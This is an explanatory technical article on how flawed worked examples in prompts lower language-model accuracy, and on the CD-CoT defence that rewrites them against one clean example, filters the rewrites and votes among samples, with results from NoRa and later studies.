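# Defending Language Models Against Noisy Demonstrations by Consistency Filtering and Voting

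## What noisy demonstrations are and where a defence can act

A large language model is a program that continues text by computing how likely each possible next piece is, adding one, and repeating. To get a model to do a particular task, people often include a few worked examples in the prompt, the text they send it. The model's answers then tend to follow the pattern of those examples. Examples with irrelevant or false steps can make the answers worse. Such steps are easy to miss because an example may contain one and still end in the right answer.

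Consistency filtering and voting is a defence against noisy demonstrations. The model rewrites the flawed examples, a filter removes the rewrites that no longer reach the known answers, and a vote among several attempts settles the new question. The most fully developed version is Contrastive Denoising with Noisy Chain-of-Thought (CD-CoT), which Zhou, Tao and colleagues (2024) published in *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* They tested it on GPT-3.5 and other models of that period. Newer systems have since replaced those models, but the weakness has persisted. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, found that a single example with a corrupted rule substantially lowered performance on tasks where the model must infer the rule from examples. *Lost in the Noise*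 (2026) reports a similar weakness when the prompt contains other kinds of distracting material.

### Demonstrations, rationales and chain of thought

In-context learning is doing a new task from worked examples in the prompt, called demonstrations. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, studied this ability at length in GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights (the numbers that training adjusts). They distinguished prompts with no demonstrations (zero-shot), one (one-shot) and a few (few-shot), typically 10 to 100. The weights do not change in any of these cases.

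Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns a new task from the demonstrations or recognises one from its training, and the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) still lists several interpretations. Either way, demonstrations affect the model only through the prompt, so a defence can remove a bad one by editing the prompt, without retraining the model.

The running example is a sum in base 9, which uses the digits 0 to 8 and makes each place worth nine times the place to its right. In base 9, 86 + 57 is 154, rather than the 143 it would be in base 10. The slides for Zhou and colleagues' conference talk pose the question 62 + 58 in base 9, then put three solved sums in front of it: 86 + 57 = 154, 63 + 34 = 107 and 31 + 58 = 100. The right answer to 62 + 58 is 131, but a model that adds in base 10 will return 120.

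Three bare sums leave the model to infer the method. A demonstration can also include a rationale, a series of written steps between the question and the answer that spells the method out. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) gave models eight demonstrations with rationales. Before answering new questions, the models wrote out similar steps, which the paper calls a chain of thought. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this approach raised accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems, from 16% to 47%, and that it has been standard practice since. But each written step is another place where the prompt can contain an error.

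### What noise looks like

Here is a shortened rationale for 86 + 57, as it might appear in a prompt. Steps 3 and 6 do not belong in it.

1. Base 9 has the digits 0 to 8.
2. In base 10, 6 + 7 = 13.
3. 13 + 8 = 21.
4. 13 is too large for one digit. 13 mod 9 = 4, so write 4 and carry 1.
5. In base 10, 8 + 5 + 1 = 14. 14 mod 9 = 5, so write 5 and carry 1.
6. 5 + 9 = 14.
7. The leading digit is 1, so the answer is 154.

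Both stray steps, 3 and 6, are correct in base 10 but wrong in base 9, where 13 + 8 = 22 and the digit 9 does not exist. The proper steps also use base 10, but they are labelled as base 10 and their results are converted immediately. The stray steps have no such label. No later step uses their results, so the answer is still 154, and a reader who checks only the answer will accept this demonstration. A model that imitates it may add a similar step to its own solution in a place where later steps depend on its result.

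Noise can also sit in the question or in the recorded answer. The table shows each case on the same sum.

| Where the noise sits | What the demonstration for 86 + 57 contains | What remains correct |
|---|---|---|
| Question | An added remark that 6 + 6 = 12 and 3 + 7 = 10 in base 10 | Rationale and answer |
| Rationale, irrelevant step | A sentence about the Earth's five oceans, after the digit 5 | Question, answer and the other steps |
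| Rationale, inaccurate step | 13 + 8 = 21 | Question, answer and the other steps |
| Recorded answer | 143 in place of 154 | Question |

Zhou and colleagues define an irrelevant step as one that is correct but does not help with the question, and an inaccurate step as one that bears on the question but is factually wrong. They leave aside steps that are both, which they expect to be rare. A demonstration has a noisy rationale if its question and answer are correct but its reasoning contains either kind of step. The distinction is applied a little inconsistently. The slides describe the base-10 additions as irrelevant information, while the paper classes 5 + 9 = 14 as inaccurate. Someone sorting demonstrations by hand can label a step inaccurate if it is false for the given question, and irrelevant if it is true but the solution does not need it.

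A wrong recorded answer is a different problem, and it can look plausible. *Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* (2025) gives the example of a science question about cells, tissues and organs, where the wrong answer comes from the right topic. CD-CoT does not protect against such errors because it checks the rewritten rationales against the recorded answer. If the answer to the base-9 sum were wrongly recorded as 143, the filter would discard every correct rewrite and keep those that repeat the mistake. Users therefore need to check the recorded answers before applying the procedure.

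### Where the noise comes from

Many demonstrations come from people, through crowdsourcing platforms, forums or older datasets. These contributors differ in expertise and in how closely they keep to the point. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a solution for the hypotenuse of a right-angled triangle that mentions Pythagoras's interest in music and astronomy. The aside is harmless to a human reader, but in a prompt it is an irrelevant step. Contributors with partial or outdated knowledge add inaccurate steps, and text copied from a database may no longer be true without its original context. Zhou and colleagues support these causes with psychological research and short illustrations, but they do not count how often such flaws occur in a real collection.

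Language models write demonstrations too. A user can add "Let's think step by step" to a question and save the model's solution as an example for later. Some of these solutions reach the right answer through poor reasoning. Wei and colleagues read 50 solutions in which LaMDA, a Google model, had answered a GSM8K question correctly, and found two that had reached the answer by coincidence. The count is low, but it comes from a small sample on one test and would not include solutions whose steps were true but irrelevant. Zhou and colleagues collected an example that involves a multiple-choice question about which rubber toy filled with helium makes a child happy. The model's rationale goes from loving the toy to eating cake to becoming an adult, yet its final answer, the balloon, is correct.

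Ordinary conversation also produces noisy demonstrations. Zhou and colleagues observe that when GPT-4 is asked to fix an error involving a software package, it tends to start by explaining what the package is. That explanation then stays in the prompt for every later question in the conversation.

Retrieval adds no errors of its own, but it can concentrate existing ones in a prompt. *Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a setup in which a program selects demonstrations for each new question from a pool of candidates. If the program selects by similarity, it may fill the prompt with examples that share one mistake. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Automatic Chain of Thought Prompting in Large Language Models*, using GPT-3 and 600 arithmetic questions. Without demonstrations, the model answered 128 of the questions wrongly.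 They then gave it demonstrations that it had written itself, including any errors. When the demonstrations were chosen for similarity to the new question, 46.9% of the 128 stayed wrong, compared with 25.8% when they were chosen at random.

One of their cases shows how this happens. A chef has cooked some of his potatoes, and the question asks how long the rest will take. In the retrieved demonstrations the model had worked out the time for all the potatoes, and it did the same for the new question. With randomly chosen demonstrations it answered correctly. The retrieved demonstrations had wrong answers as well as wrong rationales, so the experiment does not measure the effect of noisy rationales alone. It does show that retrieval itself was not the problem. On two other tests, where humans had annotated the solutions in the pool, choosing demonstrations by similarity did better than using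 a fixed hand-made set, with 48.0% against 46.9% on GSM8K and 39.7% against 35.8% on AQuA, a set of algebra problems.

### Drawing several solutions instead of one

A defence based on voting needs more than one solution to the same question, and a language model can produce these by sampling. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it gives one solution per prompt. Sampling draws the next token at random according to the probabilities, so repeated runs can differ.

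A setting called the temperature controls how much a model's sampled outputs differ. Each token's probability is raised to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and the results are rescaled to add up to one. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at T = 1, they have about 0.94 and 0.06 at T = 0.5, and about 0.67 and 0.33 at T = 2. As T approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.7 to 1.0 as the usual range for drawing varied solutions, and Zhou and colleagues used 1.

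A reasoning sample is one solution, including its steps, drawn from a language model. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) proposed drawing several samples and returning the most common final answer, a method it named self-consistency. If five samples for 62 + 58 end in 131, 120, 131, 141 and 131, the method returns 131, although the correct answer is 120. It ignores the steps, so two samples that reach 131 by different routes count as agreeing.

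Wang and colleagues reasoned that a hard problem usually has several correct routes to one answer, while incorrect solutions are less likely to reach the same answer. They offered this as a hypothesis about models, and a shared mistake in the prompt could break it. The method also needs answers that a program can compare, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. For free text, someone would first have to define when two answers agree.

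### Before the model reads the demonstrations, or after it has answered

Someone who controls the prompt but not the model can act at two points.

A defence can act before the model reads the demonstrations, when the operator can discard suspect ones, choose them differently or repair them. Zhang and colleagues sorted the questions into clusters and took one from each, so that a single type of mistake could not fill the prompt. They also favoured short questions with short rationales, because wrong demonstrations were often long. Zhou and colleagues found that models did poorly at removing noise unaided, so their method, CD-CoT, repairs demonstrations by judging them against one clean demonstration, which a person has checked and trusts to be correct throughout. They argue that this is easier to obtain than the other kinds of help researchers have used, such as the correct answer to the new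 question or the position of the first error.

A defence can also act after the model has answered, as self-consistency does. It needs no clean demonstrations, but it takes more compute to draw the extra samples. Because the prompt is unchanged, every sample comes from the same flawed demonstrations, and if these push most of the samples towards 120, the vote will return 120. Voting works well against errors that vary from one sample to the next, but repairing the demonstrations works better against an error that all the samples would otherwise inherit, which is the reason for using both.

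Some defences require access to the model itself, so they aren't available to someone who can only send prompts. *Lost in the Noise* also covers training a model on material that contains distractors. Jiao and colleagues switched off a few attention heads, the components that relate one part of the text to another, and improved performance on corrupted prompts by over 10%.

CD-CoT works at both points by rewriting, filtering, sampling and voting, in that order. The model receives each noisy demonstration alongside the clean one and writes several new versions of its rationale. A filter then drops any rewrite whose final answer differs from the recorded answer. For example, if the recorded answer to 86 + 57 is 154, the filter drops a rewrite that ends in 143. The operator uses the remaining rewrites to build several contexts, which are complete prompts containing a set of demonstrations, including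 the clean one, followed by the new question. The model generates reasoning samples from every context, and the most frequent final answer becomes the result. Rewriting and filtering don't use the new question, so an operator with a fixed set of demonstrations can do them once and reuse the results, but sampling and voting have to run again for every question.

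## Measuring how much the noise costs

Noisy demonstrations don't always do enough harm to justify a defence, and some models answer just as well with no demonstrations. An operator can check by testing the model on the same questions three times: with no demonstrations, with clean ones and with the suspect ones. The clean score minus the score without demonstrations is how much good demonstrations help, and the clean score minus the suspect score is how much the noise lowers the score.

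### Running the comparison

The clean and suspect demonstrations should differ only in their noise, so a person makes the clean set by taking some of the suspect demonstrations and correcting or deleting the bad steps, leaving the questions and answers unchanged. If the prompt has three fixed demonstrations, this already repairs it, and nobody needs an automatic defence. The comparison matters more when the demonstrations come from a pool too large to check by hand. The operator can then clean a random sample and build two sets of prompts from it, one with the original demonstrations and one with the cleaned versions.

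What to do next depends on the scores:

- If clean demonstrations do no better than none, leave the demonstrations out.
- If suspect demonstrations do as well as clean ones, use them as they are.
- If clean demonstrations beat none and the suspect ones fall short of them, try a defence. Repairing the rationales can win back roughly the gap between clean and suspect, and voting may add something on top.
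- If suspect demonstrations do worse than none, take them out straight away, even while working on a repair.

Small gaps can come from chance. Every run uses the same questions, so the operator can check for this by counting the questions on which two prompts lead to different results. Suppose that, out of 300 questions, the model gets 40 right only with the clean demonstrations and 20 right only with the suspect ones. The gap is 20 questions, or 6.7 percentage points. Its standard error, the typical size of a chance fluctuation, is roughly √(40 + 20) / 300, or 2.6 points, so the gap is probably real, while a gap of 2 points could easily be due to chance.

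The program that extracts the answers can also distort the result. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan et al., 2025) found that common evaluation software for GSM8K takes the last number in a model's output as the answer. Without demonstrations, models often put the answer inside a "boxed" formatting command, and the software misread some of these. Demonstrations appeared to raise accuracy, but once the researchers corrected the error, the prompt without demonstrations did best. An operator should read some of the answers marked wrong in each run before trusting the scores.

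### How NoRa adds noise

Zhou and colleagues built a test set called NoRa, short for Noisy Rationales, to measure the damage under controlled conditions. Its 26,391 questions fall into five subsets:

- addition in base 9 (4,024 questions)
- addition in base 11 (9,269)
- translating an English command into a sequence of actions, where the answer is as long as those in the demonstrations (4,182)
- the same kind of translation, where the answer is longer than those in the demonstrations (3,920)
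- working out family relations, such as who an aunt's sister's mother is (4,996)

The two translation subsets, called symbolic in the paper, use a small artificial language. "Turn around right", for example, means turning right four times. The longer answers test whether a model can extend a rule beyond the cases it has seen.

Every demonstration starts with a correct rationale. The researchers then insert noisy steps after some of the correct ones at a rate called the noise ratio, which is 0.3 for easy, 0.5 for medium and 0.8 for hard. The expected number of noisy steps is the number of correct steps times the noise ratio, rounded to the nearest whole number. A rationale for a sum has eight correct steps, so it receives two, four or six noisy ones. At the hard level, 6 of the 14 steps are therefore noisy, or 43%, although the noise ratio is 0.8.

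The irrelevant steps are general facts, such as a remark in a family-relations rationale that mitochondrial DNA always comes from the mother. The inaccurate steps are errors, such as 5 + 9 = 14 in the base-9 rationale shown earlier. The questions and answers stay correct.

This design isolates the effect of the noise, because the clean and noisy prompts are otherwise the same. The noise is also more orderly than in a real collection, because all the correct steps are still there, in the right order, and a model could in principle skip the rest. A contributor who misunderstands a method may leave out a correct step, and NoRa doesn't cover that case.

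### What GPT-3.5 and its contemporaries lost

Zhou and colleagues ran most of their tests on a version of GPT-3.5 from June 2023, with three demonstrations per prompt and a temperature of 1. For each task, they had the model answer 300 questions five times each. The table shows the percentage of correct answers without any defence.

| Task | No demonstrations | Clean | Irrelevant steps (easy / medium / hard) | Inaccurate steps (easy / medium / hard) |
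|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base 9 | 7.2 | 46.4 | 39.3 / 30.3 / 26.6 | 23.2 / 10.1 / 6.0 |
| Base 11 | 5.5 | 23.9 | 19.1 / 13.6 / 10.7 | 14.0 / 6.7 / 3.6 |
| Symbolic, equal length | 8.8 | 32.7 | 28.1 / 25.1 / 23.0 | 29.1 / 26.1 / 22.7 |
| Symbolic, longer | 0.0 | 9.2 | 6.3 / 7.2 / 6.0 | 7.0 / 6.8 / 6.0 |
| Family relations | 40.0 | 45.7 | 44.3 / 42.3 / 41.4 | 36.7 / 33.4 / 28.3 |

In base 9, clean demonstrations raised accuracy by 39.2 points. Hard irrelevant noise removed about half of that gain, while hard inaccurate noise removed all of it and left accuracy slightly lower than with no demonstrations. The same happened in base 11.

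On the family-relations task, GPT-3.5 could already answer 40.0% of the questions without demonstrations. Clean demonstrations added only 5.7 points, so even easy inaccurate noise made them worse than none. On the symbolic tasks, irrelevant and inaccurate steps lowered accuracy by about the same amount, and noisy demonstrations were always better than none. With the same amount of noise, an operator would therefore drop the demonstrations for the family-relations task but try to repair them for a symbolic task.

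Temperature also affects these scores. On base 9 with clean demonstrations, accuracy rose from 46.4% at a temperature of 1 to 61.0% with greedy decoding, as the model got better at following a good method. Greedy decoding did not help against the worst noise, hard inaccurate noise, where accuracy in that test was 5.0% at both settings. A defence compared with an undefended model at a temperature of 1 has an easier baseline to beat, so someone judging the defence should ask for the greedy score too.

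#### Other models of the period

Zhou and colleagues repeated part of the test with medium noise on Gemini-Pro, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama2-70B. Depending on the task, inaccurate steps lowered Gemini-Pro's scores by 7.8 to 66.8 points, Mixtral's by 4.2 to 23.8, and Llama2's by 1.0 to 2.2. Irrelevant steps lowered scores less, by up to 15.7 points for Gemini-Pro, 11.2 for Mixtral and 2.0 for Llama2.

Gemini-Pro, the strongest model, lost the most accuracy. It solved 12.7% of the base-9 sums without demonstrations and 88.0% with clean ones. Inaccurate steps must have lowered that score to 21.2%, because only this task had a clean score high enough to fall by 66.8 points. Llama2 solved just 4.9% with clean demonstrations, so it had little to lose. A small drop can therefore mean either that a model resists noise or that it gained little from clean demonstrations. Comparing its clean score with its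 score without demonstrations shows which explanation applies.

#### Adding more demonstrations

In the noisy conditions every demonstration contained noise, so adding more did not dilute it. Extra demonstrations still helped as long as the method was recognisable. Going from one demonstration to five raised GPT-3.5's base-9 accuracy from 24.8% to 50.5% with clean rationales and from 17.5% to 25.6% with easy inaccurate noise. In base 11 with hard irrelevant noise, accuracy rose from 7.7% to 16.1%. With hard inaccurate noise, base-9 accuracy fell from 11.3% to 5.7%, apparently because each new demonstration reinforced the errors.

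#### Shuffling correct demonstrations

The researchers also tested whether matching each rationale to its question matters. They took three clean demonstrations and swapped the questions, the rationales or the answers among them. The swapped text was correct in its original demonstration but was now in the wrong one.

On base-9 sums, shuffling the questions barely changed accuracy (45.5%, against 46.4% unshuffled). Shuffling the rationales lowered it to 34.5%, and shuffling the answers lowered it to 35.7%. All three are far above the 6.0% with hard inaccurate noise. GPT-3.5 seems to have learned the general method from the rationales, even when they belonged to other questions, and false steps corrupt the method itself. On the equal-length symbolic task, shuffling had almost no effect.

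Zhou and colleagues conclude that shuffled demonstrations are still better than none, but the results for family relations show no benefit. The three shuffled versions scored between 38.7% and 39.8%, against 40.0% without demonstrations, though these differences are too small to show harm.

### Whether newer models still lose accuracy

The models in these tests date from 2023 and early 2024, so an operator can't infer from their scores how much a current model would lose. NoRa is still used, though partly for another purpose. *FACT-E* (Sun, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) used two of its task types to test a way of spotting flawed rationales. The method cuts a rationale at several points, has the model write an alternative ending with a deliberate error, and asks it which ending follows better from the beginning. A rationale gets a high score if the model consistently prefers it to the corrupted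 versions. An operator could use these scores to identify suspect demonstrations, but would still need the three runs to find out whether those demonstrations do any harm.

#### One wrong demonstration among several

Jiao and colleagues provide the closest recent evidence. They tested four small models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. In one task, a question mark stands for plus, minus or times, and the model has to work out which from the demonstrations. In the other, it learns what invented words mean. Each prompt had four, six or eight demonstrations, and the researchers changed one of them to follow a different rule.

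For example, a prompt might contain 8 ? 6 = 14, 3 ? 5 = 8, 7 ? 2 = 5 and 9 ? 4 = 13. Three of these are additions and one is a subtraction, so the best answer to 6 ? 3 is 9. A model that follows the subtraction example will answer 3.

Across all cases, one such change lowered accuracy by 16 points on average and by 58 points at worst. Accuracy fell even when the prompt had seven correct demonstrations and only one wrong one, and the size of the drop depended on where the wrong one appeared. In the arithmetic task, when the change turned a correct answer into a wrong one, Qwen3-4B had used the rule from the corrupted demonstration 81% of the time, and Llama-3.2-3B 71% of the time. The Qwen3 models had this problem even though they wrote out extended reasoning before answering.

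These demonstrations had no rationales, and the error was in the recorded answer, which CD-CoT does not correct. The study is still relevant to noisy rationales because it shows that a correct majority in the prompt does not reliably outweigh a single bad example. But it provides little evidence about larger models, which may be less affected by bad examples.

#### Distracting text and reasoning models

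*Lost in the Noise* tests larger models, all from 2025, but with a different kind of noise. The researchers took eleven existing datasets covering answering from retrieved documents, reasoning, alignment and tool use. They ran each one with no distractor, a random document, an unrelated chat history, and a "hard negative", a passage that another model wrote to resemble the question without helping to answer it. Removing distractors that might help left 2,766 examples for each setting. The table shows the average scores of five of the seven models.

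| Model | No distractor | Random document | Unrelated chat | Hard negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 58.4 | 45.2 | 46.5 | 32.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | 11.6 | 23.0 | 6.3 |

The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to 80%, comes from the last row. The averages are harmonic means, which a single very low score can pull down sharply, and the distilled DeepSeek model scored 0.8% on one tool-use dataset with hard negatives. An ordinary average of its eleven scores still falls substantially, from 48.5% to 26.8%, or about 45%.

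The losses also varied a lot between datasets, and a strong score on clean questions did not predict how well a model would handle noise. On AIME25, a set of competition mathematics problems, hard negatives lowered Gemini-2.5-Pro's score only from 87.7% to 83.2%, while DeepSeek-R1's fell from 76.0% to 41.4%. On BBEH-Mini, another reasoning test, Gemini-2.5-Pro's score dropped from 70.2% to 35.2%.

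The researchers tried several obvious remedies that did little, including changing the prompt, controlling its contents more carefully, and training the model further on examples with distractors. For Qwen3-4B with hard negatives, the average score was 24.6 without a remedy, 25.0 with extra prompting, and 16.7 after supervised training, which made the model lose other skills. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers raised the score to 31.5, and an additional reward for picking out the helpful information raised it to 33.4. The paper counts the answer-only reward among the failures, which seems harsh for this case, but the same reward lowered the other trained model's score when the distractor was an unrelated chat. In the noisy settings, accuracy declined as the models used more reasoning tokens.

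None of these distractors was a demonstration, and nothing in the prompt presented them as examples to imitate, so the results can't replace a test with noisy rationales. They do show that reasoning at length doesn't guarantee that a model will ignore bad material in its prompt.

### Leaving the demonstrations out

The simplest alternative to defending against noisy demonstrations is to delete them. For school and competition mathematics, this now works well with many models. Cheng and colleagues tested it on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems, using models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Ministral families. They compared a bare instruction to reason step by step with prompts that also contained eight demonstrations, chosen in seven ways. In most cases the bare instruction did as well or better. In the few exceptions, the demonstrations mostly helped only slightly,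 by around 0.2 points in one comparison.

Better demonstrations did little to change this result. Solutions written by two stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-Max, generally worked better than the usual rationales but only occasionally beat the bare instruction. Demonstrations did significantly improve the weaker and older models Llama-3.2-1B, Llama2-7B and Qwen-7B. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) similarly concludes, for models with 7 to 8 billion weights, that chain-of-thought prompting helps less as models learn to write out their reasoning unprompted, and that any remaining gains from well-chosen examples probably come from the examples' quality rather than the format.

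Cheng and colleagues also damaged the demonstrations by replacing half of the text with "XXX", shuffling all the words, or replacing every word. The accuracy of the Qwen2.5 models hardly changed in most settings, which shows that they could do without the demonstrations. The researchers suggest that strong models largely ignore demonstrations on these tasks. But this noise is unreadable, so it gives the model no false method to copy. A fluent rationale with 5 + 9 = 14 in the middle could still mislead it, so the experiment doesn't show that flawed demonstrations are safe to keep.

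Whether the demonstrations can be deleted depends on what they contribute. If they only show the model how to format its answer, an instruction can usually replace them. If they teach a method, the model may already be able to use it without them, and the run without demonstrations will show whether it can. GPT-3.5 mostly failed at base-9 addition even though the question named the base, but a newer model may do better.

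Jiao and colleagues chose tasks whose rules appear only in the demonstrations. Without demonstrations, their models got 32% to 42% of the arithmetic questions right, close to the one in three expected from guessing among three operators. With four clean demonstrations, they got 83% to 99% right. For the invented words, accuracy rose from 3–8% to 82–99%. Models probably also depend on demonstrations for private codes, house styles and unusual labelling schemes, unless someone can write the rule down as an instruction.

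For such tasks, a middle option between deleting the demonstrations and repairing them is to keep the questions and answers, remove the rationales, and ask the model to answer directly. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) provide some support for this in *The Curse of CoT*. They tested 16 models on nine datasets in which the model has to infer a rule from pairs of inputs and outputs. One was SCAN, the source of NoRa's symbolic tasks. Answering directly beat writing out a chain of thought by 5.1 points on average, and the gap widened when they added more demonstrations on two of the datasets.

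Part of the reason seems to be the distance between the demonstrations and the answer. When models had to recite Shakespeare's sonnets before answering, accuracy generally fell as the recitation grew longer. The models were also worse at stating the rule than at applying it once they had it. On one dataset, they inferred the rule and applied it correctly in 5.32% of cases, yet their chain-of-thought answers were right in 16.65%. They must have picked up the pattern in some way that did not appear in their written reasoning.

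Zheng and colleagues used demonstrations that never had rationales, so they didn't test the effect of removing noisy ones. The main difficulty in their tasks was finding the rule. For a task with a long calculation, such as base-9 addition, direct answers may well be worse. An operator can test this by adding a fourth run to the comparison, with the rationales removed from the suspect demonstrations. This requires no manual checking, since the questions and answers don't change.

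## Rewriting a noisy demonstration against a clean one

In CD-CoT's first step, the prompt pairs each noisy demonstration with a clean one, and the model rewrites the noisy one. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite each noisy demonstration five times, so a set of three produced 15 rewrites. They used the same clean demonstration for every rewrite within a task.

### The prompt and its parts

The prompt opens with a short instruction. The two demonstrations follow, each set out as a question, an explanation and an answer. The instruction contains:

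- a statement that the two examples belong to the same type of task
- a label for the first example, whose explanation and answer are both correct
- a label for the second, which has a "distracted explanation and correct answer"
- a request to follow the first example and give a correct explanation and answer for the second, logically consistent with the first

The labels show the model which example to trust and that the fault in the other lies in its explanation, so the model doesn't have to guess. Without the second label, the model might also doubt the answer and solve the question from scratch, which GPT-3.5 did badly in base 9. The operator requests an answer in order to compare it with the recorded one when filtering the rewrites.

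The exact wording of the instruction seems to matter little. Zhou and colleagues tried a shorter and a longer version on base-9 addition with medium noise. When the demonstrations had irrelevant steps, accuracy was 49% with the original wording, 46% with the short version and 47% with the long one. With inaccurate steps, it was 48%, 46% and 48%. The undefended model scored 28% with irrelevant steps and 8% with inaccurate ones. If the researchers used their usual 300 questions, chance could produce gaps of two or three points. All three versions kept both labels, so the experiment doesn't show what happens without them.

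### A rewrite step by step

One of the paper's examples is 86 + 57 again, this time with the stray steps 9 + 8 = 17 and 14 + 8 = 22. The table shows it beside 47 + 58, the clean demonstration for base-9 addition, along with GPT-3.5's rewrite.

| Step | Clean demonstration, 47 + 58 | Noisy demonstration, 86 + 57 | Rewrite, 86 + 57 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0 to 8 | 0 to 8 | 0 to 8 |
| Stray step | none | 9 + 8 = 17 | none |
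| Right column | 7 + 8 = 15 in base 10 | 6 + 7 = 13 in base 10 | 6 + 7 = 13 in base 10 |
| Conversion | 15 mod 9 = 6, carry 1 | 13 mod 9 = 4, carry 1 | 13 mod 9 = 4, carry 1 |
| Left column | 4 + 5 + 1 = 10 in base 10 | 8 + 5 + 1 = 14 in base 10 | 8 + 5 + 1 = 14 in base 10 |
| Stray step | none | 14 + 8 = 22 | none |
| Conversion | 10 mod 9 = 1, carry 1 | 14 mod 9 = 5, carry 1 | 14 mod 9 = 5, carry 1 |
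| Result | Leading digit 1, answer 116 | Leading digit 1, answer 154 | Leading digit 1, answer 154 |

The rewrite keeps the proper steps almost word for word and leaves out the stray ones. Zhou and colleagues assume the model finds the noise by comparing the two rationales. Only the proper steps have counterparts in the clean demonstration, so the model could drop 14 + 8 = 22 without recognising that it is false in base 9.

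The model still has to adapt the clean pattern to the new sum. In 47 + 58, both columns produce a carry. In another noisy demonstration, 42 + 53, the right column is 2 + 3 = 5, with nothing to carry. Its steps also contain six irrelevant facts, including the nine realms of Norse mythology and the five human senses. GPT-3.5's rewrite kept the correct remark that 5 fits in a single digit and dropped the irrelevant facts around it.

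NoRa's noisy rationales still contain every correct step, so the model only has to delete the rest. Success on NoRa doesn't show that the model could correct a wrong step, such as 13 mod 9 = 5, or supply a missing carry.

### One demonstration at a time, five times over

The model rewrites each noisy demonstration in a separate prompt alongside the clean one, so half of the worked material in each prompt is trustworthy. If three noisy demonstrations shared a prompt with the clean one, only a quarter would be trustworthy, and a mistake common to all three could look like the normal method. Separate prompts also let the operator retry one demonstration if all its rewrites are bad, and keep the rewrites of the others.

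Generating several rewrites makes it more likely that at least one is sound. If each is independently sound with probability p, the probability that at least one of N is sound is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For N = 5, that is 97% when p is 0.5 and 67% when p is 0.2. The real figure is probably lower, because all five attempts start from the same prompt and may share a mistake. The model also has to sample, since greedy decoding would return the same rewrite five times. Zhou and colleagues chose five to balance variety against compute.

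Contrasting good and bad reasoning predates CD-CoT. *Contrastive Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2023) used demonstrations with both a valid and an invalid rationale to test whether a model can learn from mistakes as well as from correct examples. The model sees the invalid rationales, which lead to wrong answers, while it answers the new question. CD-CoT uses the contrast earlier, to repair the demonstrations, so its final prompt contains the repaired versions and the clean demonstration but not the noisy originals.

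### Trying to remove the noise without a clean demonstration

In their conference slides, Zhou and colleagues call a clean demonstration the "minimal requirement" for removing noise. Their evidence comes from methods that rely on the model alone. Besides self-consistency, they ran four of these on NoRa with GPT-3.5:

- In intrinsic self-correction, the model answers the new question, looks for problems in its answer and writes an improved one. The demonstrations stay as they are.
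- In Self-Polish, the model refines each noisy demonstration three times, with no clean one for comparison.
- In SmoothLLM, a program changes random characters in the rationales before the model answers. It does this five times, and the most common answer wins. The method began as a defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules.
- In self-denoising, a program masks random parts of the rationales and the model fills the gaps, then answers using the result. This also happens five times and ends in a vote.

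The table gives the average accuracy over the three noise levels, with irrelevant steps before the slash and inaccurate steps after it.

| Task | No defence | Self-correction | Self-Polish | Random characters | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base 9 | 32.1 / 13.1 | 15.0 / 14.8 | 24.3 / 17.6 | 23.1 / 18.8 | 29.1 / 16.8 |
| Base 11 | 14.5 / 8.1 | 7.4 / 5.5 | 16.0 / 11.9 | 7.9 / 9.7 | 12.5 / 10.3 |
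| Symbolic, equal length | 25.4 / 26.0 | 17.3 / 18.5 | 22.8 / 23.2 | 19.0 / 20.4 | 10.4 / 10.5 |
| Symbolic, longer | 6.5 / 6.6 | 3.7 / 3.7 | 4.1 / 4.5 | 1.0 / 0.8 | 0.1 / 0.1 |
| Family relations | 42.7 / 32.8 | 22.7 / 24.6 | 47.7 / 47.6 | 49.0 / 48.7 | 57.8 / 56.3 |

Outside family relations, the largest gain was 5.7 points, and all four methods lowered accuracy on the symbolic tasks. Even with clean base-9 demonstrations, accuracy fell from 46.4% to 24.3% with self-correction and to 26.2% with Self-Polish. Self-correction prompts the model to find problems in its answers, which may have led it to change correct ones.

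Rewriting also failed in other ways. Self-Polish produced a correct, noise-free version of 86 + 57, but it was much wordier than the original. Its rewrite of a family question ended in "daughter", which is wrong because Cindy is Pamela's mother's mother's daughter, and so Pamela's aunt.

Masking left 9 + 8 = 17 in the rationale for 86 + 57 and added a new error, 14 mod 9 = 8, although the rewrite still ended with 154. In a version with irrelevant facts, the model changed a correct remark that nine is the atomic number of fluorine to "the largest number of fluorine". It had filled the masked gap with plausible text, and nothing in the prompt showed that the sentence didn't belong.

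#### Why masking did best on family relations

On family relations, masking beat even the undefended model with clean demonstrations, which scored 45.7%. It also beat the full CD-CoT procedure, which averaged 51.8% with irrelevant steps and 50.1% with inaccurate ones. But masking did not repair the rationales. Zhou and colleagues found in the logs that GPT-3.5 tended to replace a noisy rationale with just the answer, such as "niece", which removed the rest of the reasoning along with the noise. GPT-3.5 already knew enough about families to manage without the reasoning, and the vote may also have helped.

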